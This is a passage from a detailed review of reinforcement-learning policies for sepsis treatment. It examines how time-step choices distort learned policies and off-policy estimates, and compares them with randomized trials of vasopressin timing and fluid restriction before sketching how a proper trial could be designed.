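| Got none (20) | 12 | 6 (50%) | 8 | 7 (88%) |

The drug helps, since 62 of the 80 treated patients survive (78%), compared with 13 of the 20 untreated patients (65%). But among the patients recorded as having low pressure, the untreated do better. The treated patients in this group are those whose pressure stayed low despite the drug. They are the sickest of all, so the drug looks harmful. An algorithm that learns from this table would withhold the drug at low pressure and give it at normal pressure.

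Off-policy evaluation on the same table gives that policy an expected survival of 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 90%, or about 77%, compared with 75% for the clinicians, so the policy seems slightly better. But at the bedside, all of these patients have low blood pressure when the doctor has to decide. The policy would treat none of them, and 65% would survive.

Adding more patients, or a second hospital whose data the researcher built in the same way, would not change the estimate. Importance sampling and the prediction method both give 77%, so their agreement would be false reassurance. The overlap is also good, because every kind of patient in the table received both options.

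### Insulin adjustments in Boston

Frost and colleagues measured how often the corrected pairing puts events in the wrong order. They studied 12,238 patients from MIMIC-IV who were receiving continuous insulin, which nurses and doctors adjust in response to blood sugar. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high reading came before an increase in the insulin rate, and 2,049 in which a low reading came before a reduction. The median time from reading to rate change was 14 minutes for high readings and 8 minutes for low ones.

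When the reading and the adjustment fall in the same window, the corrected pairing makes the reading look like a result of the adjustment. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs, and more often with longer windows. The short delays roughly explain this, since two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour window about 77% of the time (46/60) and a four-hour window about 94% of the time (226/240). Shorter windows therefore don't help much unless they are shorter than the time doctors take to react.

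Averaging hides dangerous readings. A blood sugar of 3.2 millimoles per litre is too low and one of 14 is too high, but their average, 8.6, is normal. Longer windows also merge separate decisions into one. The AI Clinician used the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step, so ten minutes at a high dose counted the same as four hours.

The same problem probably affects blood pressure in sepsis, since doctors are unlikely to wait hours before treating a sudden drop. But Frost and colleagues measured only insulin, so their 70% figure may not apply to vasopressors.

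### Thirty virtual patients

Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial to find out whether these distortions harm patients. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery. They modelled 30 patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children) and used 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test.

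1. They trained a policy inside the simulator and stopped when it was about 70–80% as good as it could become. It played the part of a competent but imperfect doctor, and made its decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours.
2. They recorded 10 million ten-minute steps of this doctor's treatment.
3. They made three kinds of dataset from the recording. One kept the real decision times. One treated every ten minutes as a new decision, so that a two-hour infusion became twelve decisions. The third averaged the data over windows of two or four hours, with the state taken from the preceding window.
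4. On each dataset they trained three algorithms: plain imitation of the doctor, conservative Q-learning, and implicit Q-learning, which also avoids treatments that the data don't contain.
5. They ran the learned policies on the test patients, 50 training runs for each combination.

Both Q-learning methods did best with the real decision times and clearly beat the simulated doctor. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on the unprocessed data. Ten-minute windows gave results in between. Imitation trained on averaged data was the most dangerous, because nearly all of its runs ended early with blood sugar at an extreme level. A policy that copies doctors from a distorted record learns treatment no doctor gave, so imitation can be less safe than researchers often assume.

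Frost and colleagues compared these results with fitted Q-evaluation. On the averaged data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, but it was reasonably accurate on the other two kinds of dataset. They trained the evaluation model on the same simulated patients as the policies, which can inflate estimates. But they did this for every dataset, so it can't explain why only the averaged data gave such optimistic predictions.

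A few features of the trial limit what it shows about sepsis. It tested neither importance sampling nor doubly robust estimators. The simulated doctor made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors decide more often when a patient is deteriorating. Frost and colleagues also think the simulator may exaggerate the harm, because its patients have only a few measurements, so averaging loses proportionally more information.

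Frost and colleagues tested the policies with a decision every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, never every four hours. Some of the harm from four-hour windows could therefore come from using a policy more often than it was trained to act. A hospital could avoid that part of the harm by consulting the policy only every four hours, but it would then have no advice for a patient who collapses in between.

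Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real decision times and adjusting the algorithm. In their version, the training target for a decision that lasted $\Delta t$ time units is

$$y = r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where $r$ is the total discounted reward collected during that time and $V(s')$ is the value of the state at the next decision. With ten-minute units and $\gamma = 0.99$, the next state's value counts for 97% after half an hour and 89% after two hours. The ordinary method discounts once per decision, however long the decision lasted.

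Decisions are harder to identify in hospital records than in simulated data, which mark every decision, including those to leave the dose alone. When a doctor looks at the monitor and changes nothing, the records usually don't show that decision, so a researcher who counts only dose changes would miss many decisions.

### One, two, four or eight hours

Frost and colleagues could measure the true performance of their policies, but in a different disease. Sun and Tang studied real sepsis patients, so they had to rely on off-policy estimates. They divided the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays into steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, using the corrected pairing each time, and learned policies from each of the four versions.

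Policies with one-hour and four-hour steps are hard to compare because each is normally tested on data with its own step length. Sun and Tang therefore tested every policy on all four versions of the data. They tested a four-hour policy on one-hour data by repeating its advice for four steps, and a one-hour policy on four-hour data by assuming that its advice for the first hour would stay the same for the other three.

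These values are weighted importance sampling estimates for the more stable of their two sets of policies, on a scale where 100 means everyone survives. The clinicians' value is 94.1.

| Step length in training | Tested on 1-hour data | 2-hour data | 4-hour data | 8-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
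| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang chose a separate policy for each cell of the table, so a row doesn't represent a single policy. Still, the estimates in the four-hour row range from 91.4 to 97.6 for the same patients, depending on how their records were divided. About six in 100 of the clinicians' patients died, so a six-point difference is as large as the clinicians' entire death rate. Ten of the 16 estimates are above the clinicians' value of 94.09, but only one has a 95% interval entirely above it, and the lower end of that interval is 94.12.

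Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned from one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and did best overall. The evidence is modest, since most of the differences are well within the intervals. Their test on longer steps also removes the main advantage of short steps, that the policy can change its advice within four hours.

Step length had a less noisy effect on how well Sun and Tang's model predicted patients' next measurements. The model's error rose from 0.23 with one-hour steps to 0.44 with eight-hour steps. But researchers can't simply choose the shortest step, because shorter steps mean more decisions per stay, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

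Studies also differ in how they define doses and survival. Sun and Tang define fluid levels by hourly rate, so 300 millilitres over four hours falls in their lowest non-zero level but in the AI Clinician's second highest. They also follow patients for at most 52 hours after the onset of sepsis and count anyone alive at the end as a survivor, so a policy that delays death past the end of the record would score as well as one that prevents it. This cutoff is presumably one reason why only 5.9% of their patients died, compared with 11.3% in hospital in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data.

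They also dropped stays shorter than eight hours so that all four versions contained the same patients. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the patients who died or recovered fastest, for whom short steps might matter most.

### The AI Clinician in the emergency department

Much sepsis treatment takes place before the patient reaches intensive care. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied the AI Clinician to patients with sepsis in the emergency department and found that the measurements the model needs were often missing. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since their team includes Matthieu Komorowski, who built the AI Clinician, and Romain Pirracchio, senior author on OVISS.

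This model uses measurements to assign each patient to a group of similar patients, so missing measurements are a serious problem. In intensive care, its developers could fill a gap with the patient's last known value, but a patient who has just arrived has none. Their other method, filling the gap from similar patients, makes the newcomer look more like a typical patient. If nobody has measured the lactate yet and the method fills in 2 when the true value is 6, the model puts the patient in a group with milder illness and recommends that group's dose.

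The four-hour step is also too long for initial fluid treatment. Guidelines suggest giving the first 30 millilitres per kilogram within three hours, so all of it falls within one step, and the model cannot advise on how fast to give it or when to stop. For a 70-kilogram patient, that dose is 2.1 litres, which the AI Clinician puts in the same top level as 600 millilitres.

The gap also affects policies meant only for intensive care. If a patient received two litres of fluid in the emergency department before arriving there and the database doesn't include that fluid, the policy's input data will show that the patient has had none. To account for this, OVISS included fluid given before the start of the record among the patient's baseline characteristics, according to CHEST Physician.

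### Which of the earlier claims are affected

Advice on vasopressors is the most vulnerable to the same-window problem, because low blood pressure is one of the main reasons for giving these drugs and they raise it within minutes. The AI Clinician appears to have this problem, since its developers summarized measurements and doses over the same four-hour steps. Their test with delayed laboratory results doesn't rule it out, because it still used blood pressure readings taken after the drug had started.

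Step length may partly explain the disagreement about vasopressors. The AI Clinician, learned from four-hour steps, recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, while Yu and Huang's policies, learned from one-hour steps, recommend about a third less. The two studies also used different rewards, so the cause is uncertain. But Sun and Tang cite a 2021 sensitivity analysis by Lu and colleagues in which switching to one-hour steps significantly changed the learned policy. Step length is less likely to explain the advice to give less fluid, which appears with both step lengths.

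Misalignment could also explain why some policies advise little or no treatment for the sickest patients, as in the invented table. The lack of untreated patients in the records is another possible explanation, because it would produce the same advice even without any error in timing.

OVISS is less exposed to this problem because it uses one-hour steps and a single decision, but its association with mortality was no longer significant with two-hour steps. Timing within the hour could also matter. Vasopressin lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so if a state included doses from after vasopressin began, doctors would seem to have started it at lower norepinephrine doses than they really did. The comparison between the rule's norepinephrine dose of 0.20 and the clinicians' 0.37 would need checking for this.

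Turning records into time steps doesn't affect the clinicians' own survival, which is a count of patients who lived. It also doesn't affect comparisons of estimators on simulators, because simulators are designed so that each treatment follows the state it responds to. The objections about overlap and unrecorded reasons for treatment apply at any step length.

Researchers could re-analyze the AI Clinician without new patients. They could keep the published policy fixed, rebuild each state from the measurements taken before the doctors changed a dose, and count how often the policy's advice changes. They could then learn a new policy from each of the three pairings in the first table and compare the estimated gains, with random dosing included as a check. If the gain shrank sharply with correctly ordered data, misalignment would explain much of the original result, but the other objections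 would still apply if the gain stayed the same.

MIMIC-IV suits this better than MIMIC-III because it gives the start, end and rate of each infusion. The order of events still depends on accurate charting. When a nurse records blood pressure once an hour and a doctor starts the drug in the same minute as a reading, the record doesn't show which came first. Some time stamps are also wrong. Researchers could leave out the ambiguous cases and report how many there were.

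## What randomized trials say about the treatments the policies recommend

In a randomized trial, doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment can't bias the comparison, and researchers can count deaths without weights or time steps. As of December 2026, no randomized trial of a learned dosing policy for sepsis appears to have been registered or reported. But trials have tested the general changes that the policies recommend, such as giving vasopressin earlier, or giving less fluid and more vasopressor, and most found about the same number of deaths either way.

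### Registered studies of learned policies

The registered studies of the AI Clinician are too small to show whether it helps patients, and they weren't designed to. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, a copy of a registry entry, describes an observational study by Imperial College London with an estimated 15 participants at two sites. XP2, in which the system runs live in intensive care, has 64 participants according to Veeva. These include both the doctors who judge the advice and the septic patients whose data the system uses, so there is no comparison group of patients. Even if all 64 were patients, split evenly between advice and usual care, the 95% interval for a difference in mortality would extend about 20 percentage points in each direction.

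XP2 and a passive evaluation of the AI Clinician that Veeva also lists exclude patients who are not meant to receive full active care, such as those for whom doctors have ruled out vasopressors. Bedside staff know which patients these are, so the studies can exclude them more reliably than researchers using MIMIC-III, who have to guess.

Hospital software could also run a proper trial. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, in which the electronic health record randomizes an estimated 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin according to their norepinephrine dose. The main aim is to show that the two groups start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses. The pilot doesn't use a learned rule, but similar software could deliver one.

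### Vasopressin at 0.1 or at 0.4

VASSPR comes closest to testing OVISS, the learned rule that starts vasopressin earlier and in more patients than doctors do. Intermountain Health ran the trial in 13 of its hospitals in Utah and Idaho, ranging from a 25-bed community hospital to a 472-bed teaching hospital. Each hospital alternated monthly between starting vasopressin when the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until they reached 0.4. The investigators chose each hospital's starting threshold at random.

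Patients kept the threshold in force when they first received a vasopressor for septic shock, even if the hospital later switched. Because each hospital used both thresholds, differences between intensive care units and between seasons affected both groups about equally. This addresses the main concern about OVISS, that attentive teams may start vasopressin early and also give better care in other ways.

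*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how the hospitals put the thresholds into practice. Doctors could order norepinephrine and vasopressin together, and a nurse started vasopressin when the other drugs reached the threshold. Pop-up messages reminded doctors who had not ordered vasopressin. Doctors could still choose another threshold or no vasopressin. The trial enrolled every adult with septic shock who received a vasopressor. It did not ask for individual consent because both thresholds were within the range of usual care.

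The investigators expected 2,050 patients and a 28-day mortality of 33% under the higher threshold, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27.6%. They ended up with 3,959 patients, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes.

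The trial had almost twice as many patients as expected, so it could detect a smaller difference, about 3.9 points on the same assumptions. If mortality was near the expected level, the 95% interval would extend roughly three points on either side of the observed difference. The trial would very probably have detected an average benefit of five points, but could easily have missed a benefit of one or two.

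The investigators estimated that about 30% of patients would never need a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, so their treatment would be the same in both groups. An average benefit of five points therefore means a benefit of about seven points among the patients whose treatment could change. Doctors could also depart from the threshold, which shrinks the difference further. If they followed it only two thirds of the time and otherwise treated patients alike in both groups, the seven-point benefit would appear as a difference of about three points across all patients.

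The idea behind the lower threshold came partly from an earlier trial, VASST, which compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in patients already on vasopressors. Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarizes intensive care research, lists its planned size as 776 patients. Vasopressin seemed to help only the subgroup with less severe shock, defined as needing less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute. For a 75-kilogram patient, that is 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the same as the median dose at which the learned rule starts vasopressin. The subgroup result and the learned rule both favored starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses, but a trial with about five times as many patients as VASST found no benefit from doing so.

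### A fixed threshold and an individual rule

VASSPR did not test the rule learned in OVISS. The rule uses a patient's lactate, urine output and other measurements each hour, and it might start vasopressin at 0.1 in one patient and at 0.4 in another. A trial of two fixed thresholds could miss any benefit of choosing the threshold for each patient.

Suppose starting treatment early rather than late lowers mortality from 34% to 30% in half of all patients and raises it from 30% to 34% in the other half. Overall mortality would be 32% whether everyone started early or everyone started late. A rule that identified the two halves and started treatment early only in the first would lower it to 30%.

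In OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues also replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one, to start vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, and found no association with death. This suggests that giving the drug early to everyone would not save lives, so VASSPR's result is roughly what they would have predicted.

But the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the outside patients, so it can't gain much by choosing whom to treat. Most of its advantage would have to come from choosing the right hour, and its median start was only an hour earlier than the doctors'. In VASSPR, the investigators expected about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold. The doctors to whom OVISS compared the rule gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, so the share given the drug in those months of VASSPR was much closer to the rule's.

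The kidney results also count against the association in the records. In OVISS, the odds of dialysis or similar support were about half as high in hours when doctors agreed with the rule. VASSPR's key secondary outcome was the number of days alive without such support up to day 28. If earlier vasopressin halved the odds of needing dialysis, the lower threshold should have increased that number, unless the benefit depended almost entirely on the rule's exact timing.

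The size of the effect on deaths is less decisive. Applying the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 to a mortality of 33% gives 28.5%, a reduction of 4.5 percentage points. VASSPR would probably have detected this difference if the lower threshold had produced all of it, but not if it had produced half.

VASSPR is strong evidence against the popular reading of OVISS, which CHEST Physician summarized as suggesting that doctors could improve outcomes by starting vasopressin "earlier and more often". It is weaker evidence against the OVISS rule itself. Before the trial's results came out, Murray and colleagues noted that the benefit in OVISS was larger than they expected from earlier trials. They also thought that selecting patients and timing the drug well might matter, which is still possible.

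Records can also mislead about harm. Among the 57 patients in de Nadal's hospital whose doctors departed from the protocol, 47.4% of those who got vasopressin early developed atrial fibrillation (about 9 of 19), compared with 13.2% of those whose doctors withheld it at high norepinephrine doses (about 5 of 38). Pooled trials suggest the opposite, with fewer cases on vasopressin. De Nadal describes the subgroup as small and exploratory, and doctors may have started the drug early because they were already worried about the patient's heart.

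Researchers could test the learned rule on VASSPR without enrolling more patients, since the investigators say others may request de-identified data once the main results are out. For each patient whose norepinephrine reached 0.1, a researcher could work out what the rule would have advised at that moment, before the two groups' treatment diverged. If the rule can identify who needs vasopressin early, outcomes in the low-threshold months should be better among patients it would have treated then, but not among those it would have kept waiting. The comparison would still be randomized, because chance would decide which threshold each patient got.

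The trial can also be a test of off-policy evaluation. "Start at 0.1" and "start at 0.4" are both policies, and researchers could estimate their values from MIMIC-IV or the Pittsburgh records with each of the usual estimators. An estimator that showed a large gain for the lower threshold would fail this test, on a question very similar to the one OVISS tried to answer. The test is fair only if researchers fix their methods before they look at the trial's result, which is harder now that the result is public.

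### Less fluid and more vasopressor

On average, Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Two large trials have compared roughly that strategy with giving more fluid and less vasopressor in patients who had just arrived at the hospital with sepsis and low blood pressure.

CLOVERS (2023) enrolled 1,563 patients at American hospitals after they had received one to three litres of fluid. The restricted group then got vasopressors early and little further fluid, while the other group got more fluid first. Over 24 hours, the restricted group received about 2.1 litres less fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted group had died before going home, compared with 14.9% of the other group. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 4.4 percentage points lower in the restricted group to 2.6 points higher.

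ARISE FLUIDS (2026) was the Australasian counterpart. Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS* describes it as a test of whether doctors should give more fluid or start a vasopressor after the first litre. Patients had received one to two litres before entering the trial. The investigators followed the assigned strategy for at least 6 hours and up to 24. The main analysis included 963 of the 1,000 patients randomized, according to St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*. The vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first day (95% interval 0.85 to 1.4 litres).

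The main outcome in ARISE FLUIDS was days alive and out of hospital up to day 90. This counts illness and readmission as well as death, which makes sense now that fewer patients die of sepsis. One doctor commenting on McMaster Optimal Aging found "nearly identical outcomes" in the two groups and thought this could end the debate. Another noted that several secondary outcomes favoured early vasopressors, though when a trial measures many outcomes, a few usually differ by chance.

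| | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,563 | 1,000, of whom 963 analysed |
| Fluid before the trial | 1 to 3 litres | 1 to 2 litres |
| Difference in fluid over 24 hours | 2.1 litres | 1.1 litres |
| Main outcome | Death before discharge home by day 90 | Days alive and out of hospital by day 90 |
| Less fluid, earlier vasopressors | 14.0% died | No clear benefit |
| More fluid, later vasopressors | 14.9% died | |

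These results limit how much of the AI Clinician's estimated gain could come from its average advice. Its estimated value implied that mortality would fall by about 14 points, from 16.4% to about 2%. Mortality in CLOVERS was similar to that 16.4%, and the trial's confidence interval puts the benefit of restricting fluid at 4.4 points at most. The remaining ten points or so would have to come from matching doses to individual patients.

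Tailoring probably could not do that much. If both groups of a trial had 16% mortality but the right choice for each patient would give 2%, less fluid would have to cut mortality from 30% to 2% in half of the patients, and more fluid would have to do the same in the other half. Doctors would surely have noticed effects that large without analyzing a database.

A smaller gain from tailoring is quite possible. The AI Clinician doesn't advise less fluid for everyone, since doctors gave more than it recommended about as often as they gave less. The trials also ended their strategies within a day, while the AI Clinician gives advice for up to 72 hours. They enrolled patients in emergency departments, where the AI Clinician works poorly. *Arise fluids* (2026), the paper that reports the Australasian trial, warns that the estimates from earlier trials were too imprecise to exclude an important benefit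 or harm. The four fluid trials pooled for the guidelines are compatible with mortality falling from 20% to about 18% or rising to 22%.

The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, while Yu and Huang's policies recommend less. Trials of higher against lower blood pressure targets come close to comparing these recommendations, because reaching a higher target takes more of the drug. Critical Care Reviews' *Faith evidence and the stars* cites two such trials, SEPSISPAM and the 65 Trial, and reports that the choice of target did not improve survival overall. If neither more nor less vasopressor helps the average patient, the large gains estimated for all these policies are suspect.

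### A protocol written by hand

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) comes closest to a successful trial of individualized dosing. Its investigators randomized patients in early septic shock to usual care or a six-hour protocol, and analysed 1,467 of them. The protocol is a policy, but doctors wrote it from their knowledge of physiology.

It starts with capillary refill time. The doctor presses the patient's fingertip until it turns white and counts the seconds until the colour returns, and more than three seconds suggests poor blood flow. In such patients, the protocol continues roughly like this:

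1. If the gap between the upper and lower blood pressure readings is less than 40, check whether the patient's heart would pump more with extra fluid, and give fluid only if it would.
2. If the gap is 40 or more but the lower reading is under 50, raise the norepinephrine dose.
3. If refill is still slow, examine the heart by ultrasound, then try a higher blood pressure target or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat in the patients likely to benefit.

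The investigators compared every patient in the protocol group with patients of similar severity in the usual-care group. Within each pair, the patient who survived 28 days won. If both or neither survived, the one with less time on organ support won, and if they were still tied, the one with the shorter hospital stay won. The protocol group won 48.9% of the comparisons and lost 42.1%, which gives a win ratio of 1.16 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.33).

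| Decided by | Protocol group won | Usual care won |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 28 days | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| Time on organ support | 26.4% | 21.1% |
| Length of hospital stay | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Most of the protocol group's advantage came from the organ support outcome. The group did only slightly better on deaths, and the difference was too small to show that the protocol saved lives. Doctors knew which group each patient was in and decided when to stop vasopressors, so this knowledge could have influenced the organ support result more easily than the result for deaths.

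The trial is encouraging for learned policies because adjusting treatment to individual patients seems to have done some good where uniform strategies had not. But a learned policy now also has to compete with a one-page protocol that needs little more than a fingertip capillary refill test, a blood pressure reading and an ultrasound machine. Most learned policies couldn't use capillary refill because it is seldom recorded in the databases.

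### A trial that would answer the question

To test whether a learned policy outperforms clinicians, a trial needs at least two groups of patients. Doctors treating the first group see the policy's recommendation on the bedside computer at each decision and are free to refuse it, while the second group receives usual care. A third group, treated with a simple written protocol, would show whether any benefit comes from the learning or just from having a consistent plan.

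The developers would have to finalize the policy before the first patient enrolls and remove any advice that fails basic safety checks. The OVISS rule is probably the best candidate. Doctors can easily follow its single yes-or-no decision, and VASSPR has shown that hospitals can build a vasopressin threshold into their ordering software.

If a trial randomizes patients, a doctor who sees the policy's advice for one patient may start treating usual-care patients the same way. Randomizing hospitals by month, as VASSPR did, reduces this problem. Some of the learning would still carry over into the usual-care months, so investigators would need to check whether usual care moved towards the policy over time. With about 21 patients per hospital per month and the correlation VASSPR's investigators assumed (0.003), a trial randomized this way would need at most 6% more patients than one that randomizes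 individuals.

The main outcome should be death from any cause within 90 days, not the composite reward used in training. Trials with composite outcomes need fewer patients, but in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 the composite improved while deaths barely changed. Dialysis is a sensible secondary outcome, given the large effect on it claimed in OVISS.

The size of the trial depends on the difference it has to detect. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the mortality rates in the two groups, each group needs about

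$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 90% chance, the constant is 10.5. Starting from a mortality of 33%, as VASSPR's investigators assumed for 28 days, the totals for two groups are:

| Mortality with the policy | Where the figure comes from | Patients for 80% | Patients for 90% |
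|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | VASSPR's planning assumption | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| 28.5% | OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 | 3,300 | 4,400 |
| 30% | A fall of three points | 7,500 | 10,100 |
| 31% | A fall of two points | 17,100 | 22,900 |
| 32% | A fall of one point | 68,900 | 92,200 |

A fall in mortality of two or three percentage points is a reasonable target. The pooled risk ratio for vasopressin in trials, 0.95, corresponds to a fall of about 1.7 points, and a policy that times the drug well might do somewhat better than that average. A fall of two points would save one patient in 50, which is worthwhile for software that costs little to run. A trial planned around the 4.5 points from OVISS would be much cheaper but would have a poor chance of detecting the most likely benefit.

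These totals assume the two groups get clearly different treatment. In a simulated intensive care unit, doctors changed just under half of their prescriptions after seeing an AI's suggestions. If doctors in the trial made only half the changes the policy advised, a potential three-point fall would shrink to 1.5 points, and the trial would need about 30,000 patients instead of 7,500. Investigators should therefore run a pilot first, like the one in Cleveland, to measure how much the advice changes the doses.

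Trials of this size are feasible. VASSPR enrolled 3,959 patients in 18 months, mostly by taking outcomes from hospital records. At the same pace, 7,500 patients would require about 25 similar hospitals and 17,100 would require about 56. Consent would be harder to arrange. VASSPR could enrol everyone because both of its thresholds were already common practice. An ethics board would be unlikely to allow that for a policy that gives doses few doctors would choose, so the policy would have to stay within the range of usual care, where off-policy evaluation also has enough overlap to work.

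The trial could also show how far to trust the estimators. Before anyone sees the results, statisticians could use the usual-care group's records to estimate the policy's mortality with each method, and publish the estimates. The deaths in the group treated with the policy's advice would then show which methods came close. If doctors followed only some of the advice, the statisticians would have to estimate mortality under that mixture of advice and usual care, using the pilot's figures for how often doctors accept each kind of recommendation.
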